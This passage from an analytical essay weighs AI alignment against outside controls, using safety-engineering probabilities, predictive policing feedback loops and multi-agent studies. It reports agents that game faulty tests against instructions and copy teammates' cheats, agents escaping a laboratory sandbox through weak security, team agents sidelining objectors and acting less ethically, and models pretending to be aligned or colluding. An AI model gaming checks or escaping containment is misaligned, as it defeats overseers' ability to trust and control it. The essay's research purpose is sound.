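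The claim is strongest for systems more capable than their overseers, though there are exceptions because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician who could never have discovered a proof can run it through a proof checker, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that traditional software can check the solutions to some other tasks as well. But nobody can judge some kinds of work, such as strategic advice on an unfamiliar problem or a huge design with one well-hidden flaw. The overseers cannot write a rule that excludes the bad answer, and would not recognise it if they saw it. If they act on such work, they are relying on the model's goals.

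None of this requires perfect alignment. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes how the car industry grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers can meet a D requirement with two components built to B if the two are properly independent. Similarly, a model that rarely attempts anything harmful and a control that usually stops it might together meet a standard that neither meets alone. If the model makes a harmful attempt in one task out of 1,000, and the control stops 99 attempts out of 100, harm gets through once in 100,000 tasks. Harm would get through more often if the model looked for gaps in the control.

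Whether one harmful action in 100,000 tasks is good enough depends on how bad the harm is and how often people use the system. At a million tasks a day, that rate means ten harmful actions a day. Casper thinks present alignment methods are probably good enough already.

If people run a system whose job gives it the means to do serious harm, and nobody outside the model can recognise and stop that harm in time, then safety requires a model aligned well enough that it rarely attempts such harm. This conditional claim is close to a truism, since nothing else is left to prevent the harm. People disagree about how many systems will meet those conditions and whether designers can avoid building them. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in October 2025 that the threats from superintelligence were remote and that people should worry about systems slightly more powerful than existing ones. Nine months later,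 agents had escaped from a leading laboratory's sandbox, so even people who consider the threats from superintelligence remote have reason to take the conditions seriously.

### If nobody can certify alignment

A system that meets the conditions is safe only if its model is sufficiently aligned. If nobody can establish that the model is aligned enough, nobody can show that the system is safe to deploy. The system may still be safe, but the people who release it are taking a risk.

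There is a limit to how much reliability testing can establish. Barak points out that commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, a rate that took decades to reach. For high-stakes uses of AI, Barak wants developers to be able to ensure compliance to any number of nines, and says that nobody yet knows how. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in *N* takes about 3*N* trials without a single failure. Matching the aviation figure would take about 48 million trials. The trials would also have to resemble ordinary use, which is hard to arrange with a model that often suspects it is being tested, and a new version of the model could require new trials.

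Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing is not enough. Engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the properties that safety requires. They have that knowledge of traditional software but not of large AI models.

A developer can respond by relying less on the model. Suppose people will tolerate one harmful action in 10 million tasks, and engineers can show that an outside control stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts this model would make. The model could then attempt harm up to once in 10,000 tasks without exceeding that limit. About 30,000 trials without an attempt would be enough to support the claim that it stays within this rate, and running that many is practical. However, the developer has escaped the dilemma by changing the system, because alignment was necessary only where no such control existed. Someone also has to certify the control against a model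 that may search for its weaknesses.

Another response is to accept less than proof, as engineers routinely do. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could contribute to losing the craft, and that it flew with waivers for unresolved problems with more than 3,000 of them. They call this an extreme example, but say that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if their operators had to resolve every uncertainty first. How much risk to accept is partly a moral and political question.

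NASA lost two Shuttles, and after each loss it could investigate and try to do better. Leveson warns that learning from accidents is no longer enough when a single accident can do so much harm, and that engineers must put more effort into preventing the first. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise hold that an existential threat requires "massive assurance" even if its probability is low. Accepting less than proof may be reasonable for an agent that handles refunds, but it is much harder to defend for a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

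For such a system, the remaining option is to hold off deployment until someone can certify that it is aligned. If the system must be aligned to be safe, nobody can yet certify alignment, and people should not gamble on an irreversible loss, then waiting is required. This conclusion is much less conciliatory than "both kinds of work are needed".

Engineers who prefer outside controls face a similar problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists how to verify that a set of rules captures what people intended as an unsolved question, so a system can perfectly enforce the wrong rules. Kroll and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking whether engineers built something correctly, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right thing. Neither generally shows how a complex system will behave in real use.

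## How harm arises when each model does what was intended

The second claim in the conciliatory reply is that people could come to serious harm even if a model were certified, beyond doubt, to pursue the goals its developers and users gave it. The phishing email shows that this is possible, but one kind of fraud is a narrow basis for a general claim. There are at least four other routes to harm, although some of the evidence people cite for them concerns models that were not aligned.

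### Großmann's three claims

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even where someone has defined it, and that it is not sufficient even where a developer has achieved it. Großmann sets aside each objection for the sake of argument before making the next, so a reader can reject the first two and still accept the third.

The first step is to choose a target. People disagree about what they want from AI, their behaviour only partly reveals their wishes, and those wishes change. Even a narrow job such as removing gender bias from a language program takes judgement. Researchers who deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" kept the one between "queen" and "female", because they considered the first a stereotype and the second part of the word's meaning. AI may also change the target, which Großmann calls "performative target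 shift". For example, if years of talking to AI systems make people more willing to let them act alone, the systems will have changed the standard by which people judge them.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) supports part of this. It surveys 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways, and annotators labelled each paper's goal. The most common label was "underspecified". But the annotators worked from titles and abstracts, and a vague literature doesn't show that precision is impossible. An instruction not to edit a program's tests is quite clear, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. So the first step is a much stronger objection to aligning AI with "human values" than to aligning a model with what a particular person asked for.

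For the second step, Großmann cites a proof from the theory of computation that no procedure can decide, for every AI system powerful enough to run arbitrary programs, whether it has a given alignment property on all possible inputs. For simpler neural networks a procedure exists, but no known one is fast in every case. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. No program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet engineers routinely prove that particular programs stop. The proofs rule out a universal test for alignment but leave open whether a developer could check one model for one job. Großmann also has practical doubts, because training signals only approximate what people want and even rare failures add up when millions of people use a model.

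The third step, Großmann's claim that alignment "does not compose", bears on sufficiency. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of light bricks can be heavy. Alignment is like lightness in this respect, because a group of aligned agents may do something that none of their developers wanted. Testing the group as a whole would help, but the group will also deal with companies, public agencies and other groups, and somebody would have to establish alignment again at each level. Leveson makes the same argument about valves. A guarantee for the parts therefore does not automatically cover the whole, but finding out how often the whole goes wrong takes evidence.

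### Users with bad aims, and help with the hard part

Whether a model that writes a phishing email is aligned depends on whose goals count. The model did what the user wanted, but its developer presumably wanted no part in fraud. Krueger doubts that aligning models with either users or developers solves the problem. Krueger compares models that obey their users to everyone waking up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Many people would start to exploit weaknesses in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit now, and the result might look a little like anarchy. Models that obey their developer are more like only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, waking up a million times smarter, which would concentrate power in very few hands.

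A developer can train its models to refuse to help criminals, but criminals don't identify themselves as such. Großmann cites a game-theoretic result that if a model cannot distinguish honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest user also helps the malicious one.

The help doesn't have to look suspicious. In one of Großmann's examples, a small group of hackers knows how to break into familiar systems but, without help, might give up on a target built on software it has never seen. A model explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code to the new environment, as it does for honest programmers every day.

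Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack has five steps, and the group has a 90% chance of managing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of managing the last. Its overall chance of success is about 1.3%. If the model's explanations raise the last figure to 50%, the overall chance rises to about 33%. The same explanations would make little difference to a group that was already good at the last step, or to one that was unlikely to manage any of the five, so a developer can't judge the risk from the model's answers alone.

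AI can also do harm by making a lawful activity easy. A public agency that invites comments on a proposal can read them all partly because writing hundreds of comments takes time. If one person can produce hundreds with a model's help, the agency may no longer be able to read them all, even though every comment is permissible.

These cases are good evidence that alignment is insufficient, because the developer would probably have approved each answer. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model often lacks the context it needs to recognise misuse.

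### A feedback loop in predictive policing

Harm can also arise when nobody has bad aims. Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will occur, and police departments use the estimates to decide where to send patrols. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives two deployed examples, the US product PredPol and a model that West Midlands Police in England use to predict knife crime. But patrols also add to those records, because officers find crimes where they are sent, and the software learns from the new records.

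Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this loop in a model simple enough to solve by hand. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime recorded in A and a black ball for every crime recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area, so the chance of patrolling an area equals its share of recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

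If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols should end up split evenly between them, but they generally don't. The long-run share is random, and its odds depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. With one of each, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The system can't correct itself because it gets no data from the area where the officer did not go.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the records contain *a* crimes in A and *b* in B, the chance that the next recorded crime is in A is 0.10*a* / (0.10*a* + 0.11*b*). B's slightly higher rate adds more records there, which lead to more patrols, which add still more records. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all of them.

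With rates this close, B's share of the records would grow extremely slowly. If the areas start with equal records and average luck, a rough calculation suggests that A's records would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B held 90% of the total. The shift is much faster in software that drops old records, as PredPol does, because recent patrols then supply most of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime and letting old records fade. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it eventually received all of them.

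Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where the police are, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. The loop is likely to be worse for offences that police discover themselves, for example by stopping and searching people, than for those that victims report.

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If police go to A 90% of the time and to B 10%, the department drops 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right shares. The remedy is a system-level control because it filters the data going into the prediction software and leaves the software itself unchanged.

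A similar loop can occur without AI. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found a similar problem in the older practice of sending officers to places with many recorded crimes. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the software sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities had suggested. These results all come from simulations. The paper also describes a randomised trial with real police, in which the evidence suggested no racial bias in arrests when software rather than human analysts chose the locations, but the trial did not examine the effects of long use.

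The software was aligned in the sense that it did what its developers built it to do, which was to predict where police would record crime. The developers may have really wanted to predict crime itself and chosen a poor stand-in, but that would be a mistake in setting the target, not a case of a model pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A more serious limitation of the example is that the software is very simple. A capable, aligned model might notice the feedback loop, explain it to the police chief and suggest the filter. The example shows that feedback can turn a harmless-looking prediction into a bad policy, but not that a more intelligent adviser would let this happen.

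### Competition and the cost of safety

A model's advice is of little use if it is too burdensome to follow. Krueger's main example of such a burden is keeping people involved in decisions. A research team may take weeks to discuss a result and agree on the next step, whereas an AI system that acted on its own results might need milliseconds. Krueger calls safety a common good because a company that insists on the discussion bears the whole delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe.

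Krueger gives an extreme case in which someone can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and nearly all of the risk falls on other people. Krueger would hope to turn the offer down, but thinks that if such systems exist, humanity probably won't last long. If a thousand companies accepted the offer each year, the risk of extinction would be about one in a thousand per year.

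Partial success in alignment might make matters worse for a time. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, since it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work, which creates a very strong incentive to deploy it before anyone understands it well enough to trust it. The argument depends on the remaining risk being large, because if a partly aligned system can make only small, visible mistakes, its owner will notice and fix them.

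In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about competition and argues that the pressure to release new models has also created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Both views may be right, but about different kinds of safety. Customers can see whether a model follows instructions and will pay for one that does, but a company that spends money on halving the risk of a catastrophe may get nothing back, because nobody can see that the risk has fallen. Krueger dislikes the phrase "alignment tax" for a related reason. It suggests that a developer can pay a fixed price for an aligned system, when much of the expense is in finding out whether the system is safe.

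Competition can therefore undermine alignment in two ways. A company may know how to align its model but choose not to because of the burden. That unaligned model's misconduct isn't evidence of how aligned models behave, though it does show that companies may not use an alignment method once it is discovered. Alternatively, a company may have an aligned model and tell it to help skip the safety checks that rivals are skipping. Only the second case involves harm from a model that does what its developer intends.

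### What happens in groups of agents

The remaining route to harm is interaction among many agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks that set business success against ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In one, agents advised a regional bank on how to expand its market and profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory loans. The other two were programming tasks. In one, false news stories attracted more readers than true ones. In the other, agents had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

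With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved better business results than single agents but acted less ethically. A language model graded the consulting proposals against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused the job more often, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical.

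Records of the teams' work suggest two causes. Managers split each job into pieces, and agents given a narrow piece, such as a web search or a financial projection, did not raise the ethical problem that a single agent doing the whole job would have considered. When other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one programming run, an agent that had written a balanced way of ranking news approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

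An agent that produces an accurate financial projection has done what its manager asked, and this is the closest the study comes to showing harm from aligned models. But the managers and the agents that wrote the final proposals were also Claude models, and they fell short of the principles Anthropic had trained them to follow.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at about 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, one of which scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. Good behaviour in single agents therefore sometimes carries over to groups, but Großmann is right that nobody should assume it does.

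De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied conformity with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical run, the program picked one of 50 agents at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. It then repeated this many times. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Their choices closely followed a formula that physicists use for magnets:

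P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here P is the chance that an agent picks the first opinion, and m is the share of agents who support it minus the share who oppose it. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own bias toward the first opinion. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion about 69% of the time. If 95% of the group supports the second, an agent picks the first only about 6% of the time, so the group stays with the second. When conformity is strong enough and the bias weak enough, a group can remain stuck on an opinion that its members would not choose if they started from an even split.

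This was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with the model Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues also made a group of 50 Gemma agents switch opinions by adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and the group kept its new opinion after the added agents left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

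The word "misalignment" in the title is too strong. An agent counts as aligned if it follows its model's default preference, but no developer intended the preferences tested, such as cats over dogs or pizza over pasta. Models also seem to conform less when a question has a correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the rate at which models followed a majority rose only from 13.3% to 16.7% when the majority belonged to their own group. In a study of people that the paper uses for comparison, the rate rose from 32% to 58%.

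*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether misconduct spreads, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were given programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the code, 94% cheated. Of those that saw only honest work, 4% did.

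Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

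Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the overall share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends a good deal on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. In another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Opus 5.5's result may not reflect a lasting difference between the companies.

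Großmann points out that neither Shen and colleagues nor De Marzo and colleagues established that their individual agents started out fully aligned. Vaid's experiments don't establish this either, and the three studies measure different things.

| Study | What counted as aligned | How single agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Following Anthropic's published principles | Better than teams, but short of a perfect score |
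| De Marzo and colleagues | Supporting the opinion that the model leans towards | Met the standard by definition, but no developer had chosen it |
| Vaid | Obeying an instruction not to cheat | 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents broke it |

The agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments were misaligned by any reasonable standard, because they did what they had been told not to do. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that aligned agents cause harm together, but much better evidence that testing an agent alone can miss how the same model behaves around other agents. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model, including people who think alignment would be enough for safety.

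### When alignment means a good outcome

Some people would call everything in this section misalignment. *AI alignment*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes the field as the study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". This is a reasonable description of an ambition. But used as a test of whether a particular model is aligned, it makes alignment sufficient for safety by definition, because any model that led to a bad outcome would count as misaligned. No evidence could then count against the claim that alignment is sufficient. Großmann finds the same problem in calling any harm "unintended" afterwards.

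A developer could not use such a test before release either, because the result would depend on how a police department keeps its records, what rival companies do and who the users turn out to be. "Alignment research" would then include designing email scanners and writing competition law. The disagreement with system safety engineers would end, but only because their work would now be called alignment research.

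The reply has more content if it is limited to cases where a model missed a target that somebody set in advance. This version works against the examples of Vaid's cheaters and, for the most part, the teams that Shen and colleagues studied. It fails against the example of the model that explained unfamiliar software to hackers, and against that of the policing software unless one blames the software for its developers' choice of target.

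A capable model with the right goals could plausibly foresee wider harm and warn people, which is a reason to expect less trouble from it than from simple policing software. But a warning only helps if the person who receives it is willing and able to act. Hackers would ignore it. A company's directors may already know that skipping a check is dangerous, but skip it because a competitor will. If alignment meant doing what the directors intended, a model that overrode them to prevent the harm would be misaligned.

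## Two ways alignment and outside controls can combine

Calling alignment necessary implies that safety requires both alignment and outside controls. If alignment is instead described as one layer in a defence in depth, each layer matters most when the other has failed, because it may still prevent harm. The two descriptions are easy to confuse, but they can lead to opposite decisions about what to improve.

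Let a be the chance that a model is adequately aligned, and s the chance that the controls around it are adequate. Assume for now that the two are independent, so that finding out about one reveals nothing about the other. If safety needs both, then

P(safe) = a × s

If either is enough, harm requires both to be inadequate, so

P(safe) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − s)

Suppose that a is 0.9 and s is 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative.

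| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Add 0.1 to s | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Add 0.1 to a | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Improving outside controls adds three times as much safety as improving alignment if both are needed, but if either one is enough, improving alignment adds seven times as much as improving the controls.

When both alignment and controls are needed, a small improvement in controls is worth a times its size, and a small improvement in alignment is worth s times its size. Improving the weaker one therefore helps more, and progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable, so the two are complements. When either is enough, the multipliers are 1 − a for controls and 1 − s for alignment. Improving the stronger one then helps more, and progress on one makes progress on the other less valuable, so they are substitutes.

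This advice assumes that equal steps cost the same, which is doubtful, since the last step from 0.9 to certainty may be impossible however much is spent. Suppose instead that the same money could halve either the chance that alignment is inadequate or the chance that the controls are. If either safeguard is enough on its own, the choice no longer matters, because both options cut the chance of harm from 7% to 3.5%. If both are needed, improving the controls is still much better, since it raises the chance of safety to about 0.59, compared with about 0.29 for improving alignment.

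The conciliatory reply calls the two kinds of work complements, which fits the formula in which both are needed. But many of the people who give that reply also recommend defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes defence in depth as creating independent layers so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Read literally, that makes alignment and outside controls substitutes. Calling them complements requires a different argument or a different account of how they combine.

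### When protections fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." A layer's worth depends heavily on whether it fails independently of the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times, but if the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single technique would.

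Real protections are usually somewhere in between. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several protections at once, as when a flood reaches both a power plant's pumps and its backup generators. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of having a spare.

Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries often estimate the effect with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose two protections each fail 10% of the time, and a fifth of each one's failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause defeats both 2% of the time. Each also fails from separate causes 8% of the time, and those failures coincide about 0.6% of the time. Both protections therefore fail together about 2.6% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

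| Number of protections | Chance that all fail if independent | If a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

After the second protection, extra layers hardly help, because none of them addresses the shared cause of failure. A less reliable protection can be the better choice. If the second one failed 20% of the time, but independently of the first, both would fail only 2% of the time.

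Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this in the 1980s. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. In a million random tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed on the same tests far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest.

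In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program good enough to test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, so using a different model or language did not remove them.

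Redundancy still helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed an average of 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that with independent failures, the average group would have failed less than one test in the million.

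The same people may use one specification of what a model should do both to train the model and to write the rules that confine it. If a bank forgets to specify that its agent should never show one customer another's details, it may neither train the agent to avoid this nor write a rule that blocks it. Both protections would then fail, even though one is inside the model and the other outside.

Using AI to check AI creates another shared cause of failure. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly do this, including in safety evaluations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same errors, as do more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that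 if related models write, defend and test a piece of software, a flaw they all tend to overlook can pass every stage.

These studies concern mistakes, and provide little evidence about whether a monitor would share another model's unintended goals. They still give developers a reason to include some controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a plain program that blocks network access. But even these controls can fail for the same reason that a model becomes misaligned. At OpenAI, for example, agents learned to look for security weaknesses because security was weak during training, and similar weaknesses let them out of their sandbox in July 2026.

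### A formula that does not assume independence

A beta factor can represent a shared cause, but not a model that searches for gaps in its controls. It is simpler to ask separately what happens when the model is misaligned and when it is aligned. Let m be the chance that the model is misaligned. Let f be the chance that harm follows from a misaligned model despite the controls, and h the chance of harm with an aligned one. Then

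P(harm) = m × f + (1 − m) × h

This holds whether or not the protections are independent. If misaligned models are good at finding gaps, f is high. If the weak security that produces misaligned models also produces leaky sandboxes, that raises f too.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that m is 0.05, f is 0.5 and h is 0.02. Misaligned models contribute 0.025 to the chance of harm and aligned ones contribute 0.019, for a total of 0.044. Perfect alignment would reduce the total to 0.020, and perfect containment of misaligned models would reduce it to 0.019. Either would remove more than half the risk. Doing both would still leave 0.020, slightly more than containment alone, because every model would then carry the risk of an aligned one. All of the remaining risk comes from aligned models, so only lowering h can reduce it.

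Both of the simpler formulas are special cases. The formula for when both protections are needed sets f to 1, which means a misaligned model always leads to harm. The formula for when either is enough sets h to 0, which means an aligned model never does. Most people who speak of layers would reject setting h to 0, since they think fraudsters can misuse an aligned model. Setting f to 1 is just as hard to defend for the hot dog app, whose f is close to 0.

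The formula also gives a better answer to whether alignment and outside controls are complements. Reducing m by a small amount reduces the chance of harm by f − h times that amount. With the numbers above, the multiplier is 0.48. What happens to it depends on the kind of control:

- A better sandbox that halves f reduces the multiplier to 0.23. It makes further alignment work less valuable, so the two are substitutes.
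- Better email scanners, or better checks on how police use predictions, might halve h without affecting f. The multiplier rises to 0.49, so these measures and alignment are complements.
- Good backups help a hospital recover whether a criminal or a misaligned agent attacked it. If they halve both f and h, the multiplier falls to 0.24, and they are substitutes for alignment.

The complementary effect is tiny here because h started small. Suppose instead that f is 0.5 and h is 0.4, because people would often put even an aligned model to bad use. Alignment then has a multiplier of only 0.1, but halving h would triple it to 0.3. So people who think institutions are working badly have the best reason to call the two kinds of work complements. Someone who mainly worries about misaligned agents, and who takes "outside controls" to mean sandboxes and monitors, should expect alignment and outside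 controls to be substitutes.

If alignment and outside controls are substitutes, success with one weakens the case for spending more on the other. Both can still be worth funding, like the two brakes on a bicycle.

The formula leaves out at least two things. It counts every harm equally, although a misaligned model might do much worse damage than a misused one. It also holds constant how widely people use AI, which Krueger's "ditch of danger" gives a reason to doubt. If better alignment cut m from 0.05 to 0.01, the chance of harm from each system would fall from 0.044 to about 0.025. But if people responded by deploying twice as many systems, the expected number of harmful cases would be about 13% higher than before.

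### Which quantity people disagree about

Many of the disputes between alignment researchers and system safety engineers turn out to concern different terms of the formula.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Can developers train a model to pursue the intended goals reliably? | m |
| Does good behaviour in tests carry over to ordinary use? | m |
| Can an organisation keep a sandbox sound while doing research in it? | f |
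| Could aligned AI systems overpower a misaligned one? | f |
| How often will a helpful model unknowingly help a criminal? | h |
| Will competition push companies to use aligned models recklessly? | h |

The phishing email and the OpenAI incident, which people on opposite sides like to cite, are therefore compatible. The email shows that h is above zero, and the incident shows that f can be high when several controls are weak or missing. Neither gives a number that would apply to a well-run hospital or a bank.

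Some disagreements are about where to put the boundaries between the terms. If people called a model misaligned whenever it led to a bad outcome, as a literal reading of Yudkowsky's description of alignment would suggest, then in the example m would be 0.044, f would be 1 and h would be 0. Alignment would then be both necessary and sufficient, but the chance of harm would still be 0.044. Two people who define "misaligned" differently could disagree about the size of m while expecting the same outcomes.

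Barak thinks that enough well-behaved AI could keep f low, but readers replied that whatever spoiled one system might spoil the rest. This worry about a common cause is also a good reason to check whether the methods developers use to lower m fail in the same circumstances.

### How much alignment techniques overlap

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven "failure modes", meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

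1. The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers don't use it.
2. AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
3. Models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned.
4. AI systems collude with one another.
5. Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
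7. Models apply what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table gives the number of failure modes to which they judged each technique prone.

| Technique | How it works | Prone to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI system rates the answers, using rules that people wrote | 6 | 0 |
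| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 | 0 |
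| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world | 1 | 2 |

The three techniques at the top share five failure modes. They are also the easiest to add to companies' current training methods, so a developer that stacks them may be adding layers that fail in the same ways. The two at the bottom avoid most of these failure modes, but they are so expensive, or would make AI so much less capable, that companies may not use them.

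Dung and Mai are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering may miss, and representation engineering is less vulnerable to several of debate's other problems. In their table, dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both, and it affects every technique except Scientist AI. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers could fit it into their usual training methods.

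The counts are judgements based on theory, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Their own discussion gives reason to question some of the counts. For example, their table doesn't list deception or collusion as conditions in which iterated amplification might fail, but they write that AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. The seven conditions are also not equally likely, and two techniques that might fail in the same condition won't necessarily fail at the same time. The comparison is therefore a good guide to possible shared causes of failure, but it can't supply a beta factor.

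The comparison also covers only techniques that change how developers train or design a model. In the formula's terms, it concerns m and gives no estimate of f or h. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but call them promising parts of a defence in depth because they work differently. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a training method and an access permission will seldom fail together, but the comparison doesn't test this. At least one of the seven failure modes seems to apply just as easily to outside controls, since a company that won't pay for careful alignment training may not pay for careful security either.

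### When the effect of a control depends on the model

Writing the quality of the controls as s suggests that engineers can measure a control once and then use it with any model. An experiment by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, gives a reason to doubt this. They studied "scaffolds", meaning what surrounds a model in a product, such as its standing instructions, memory and tools, but varied only the instructions.

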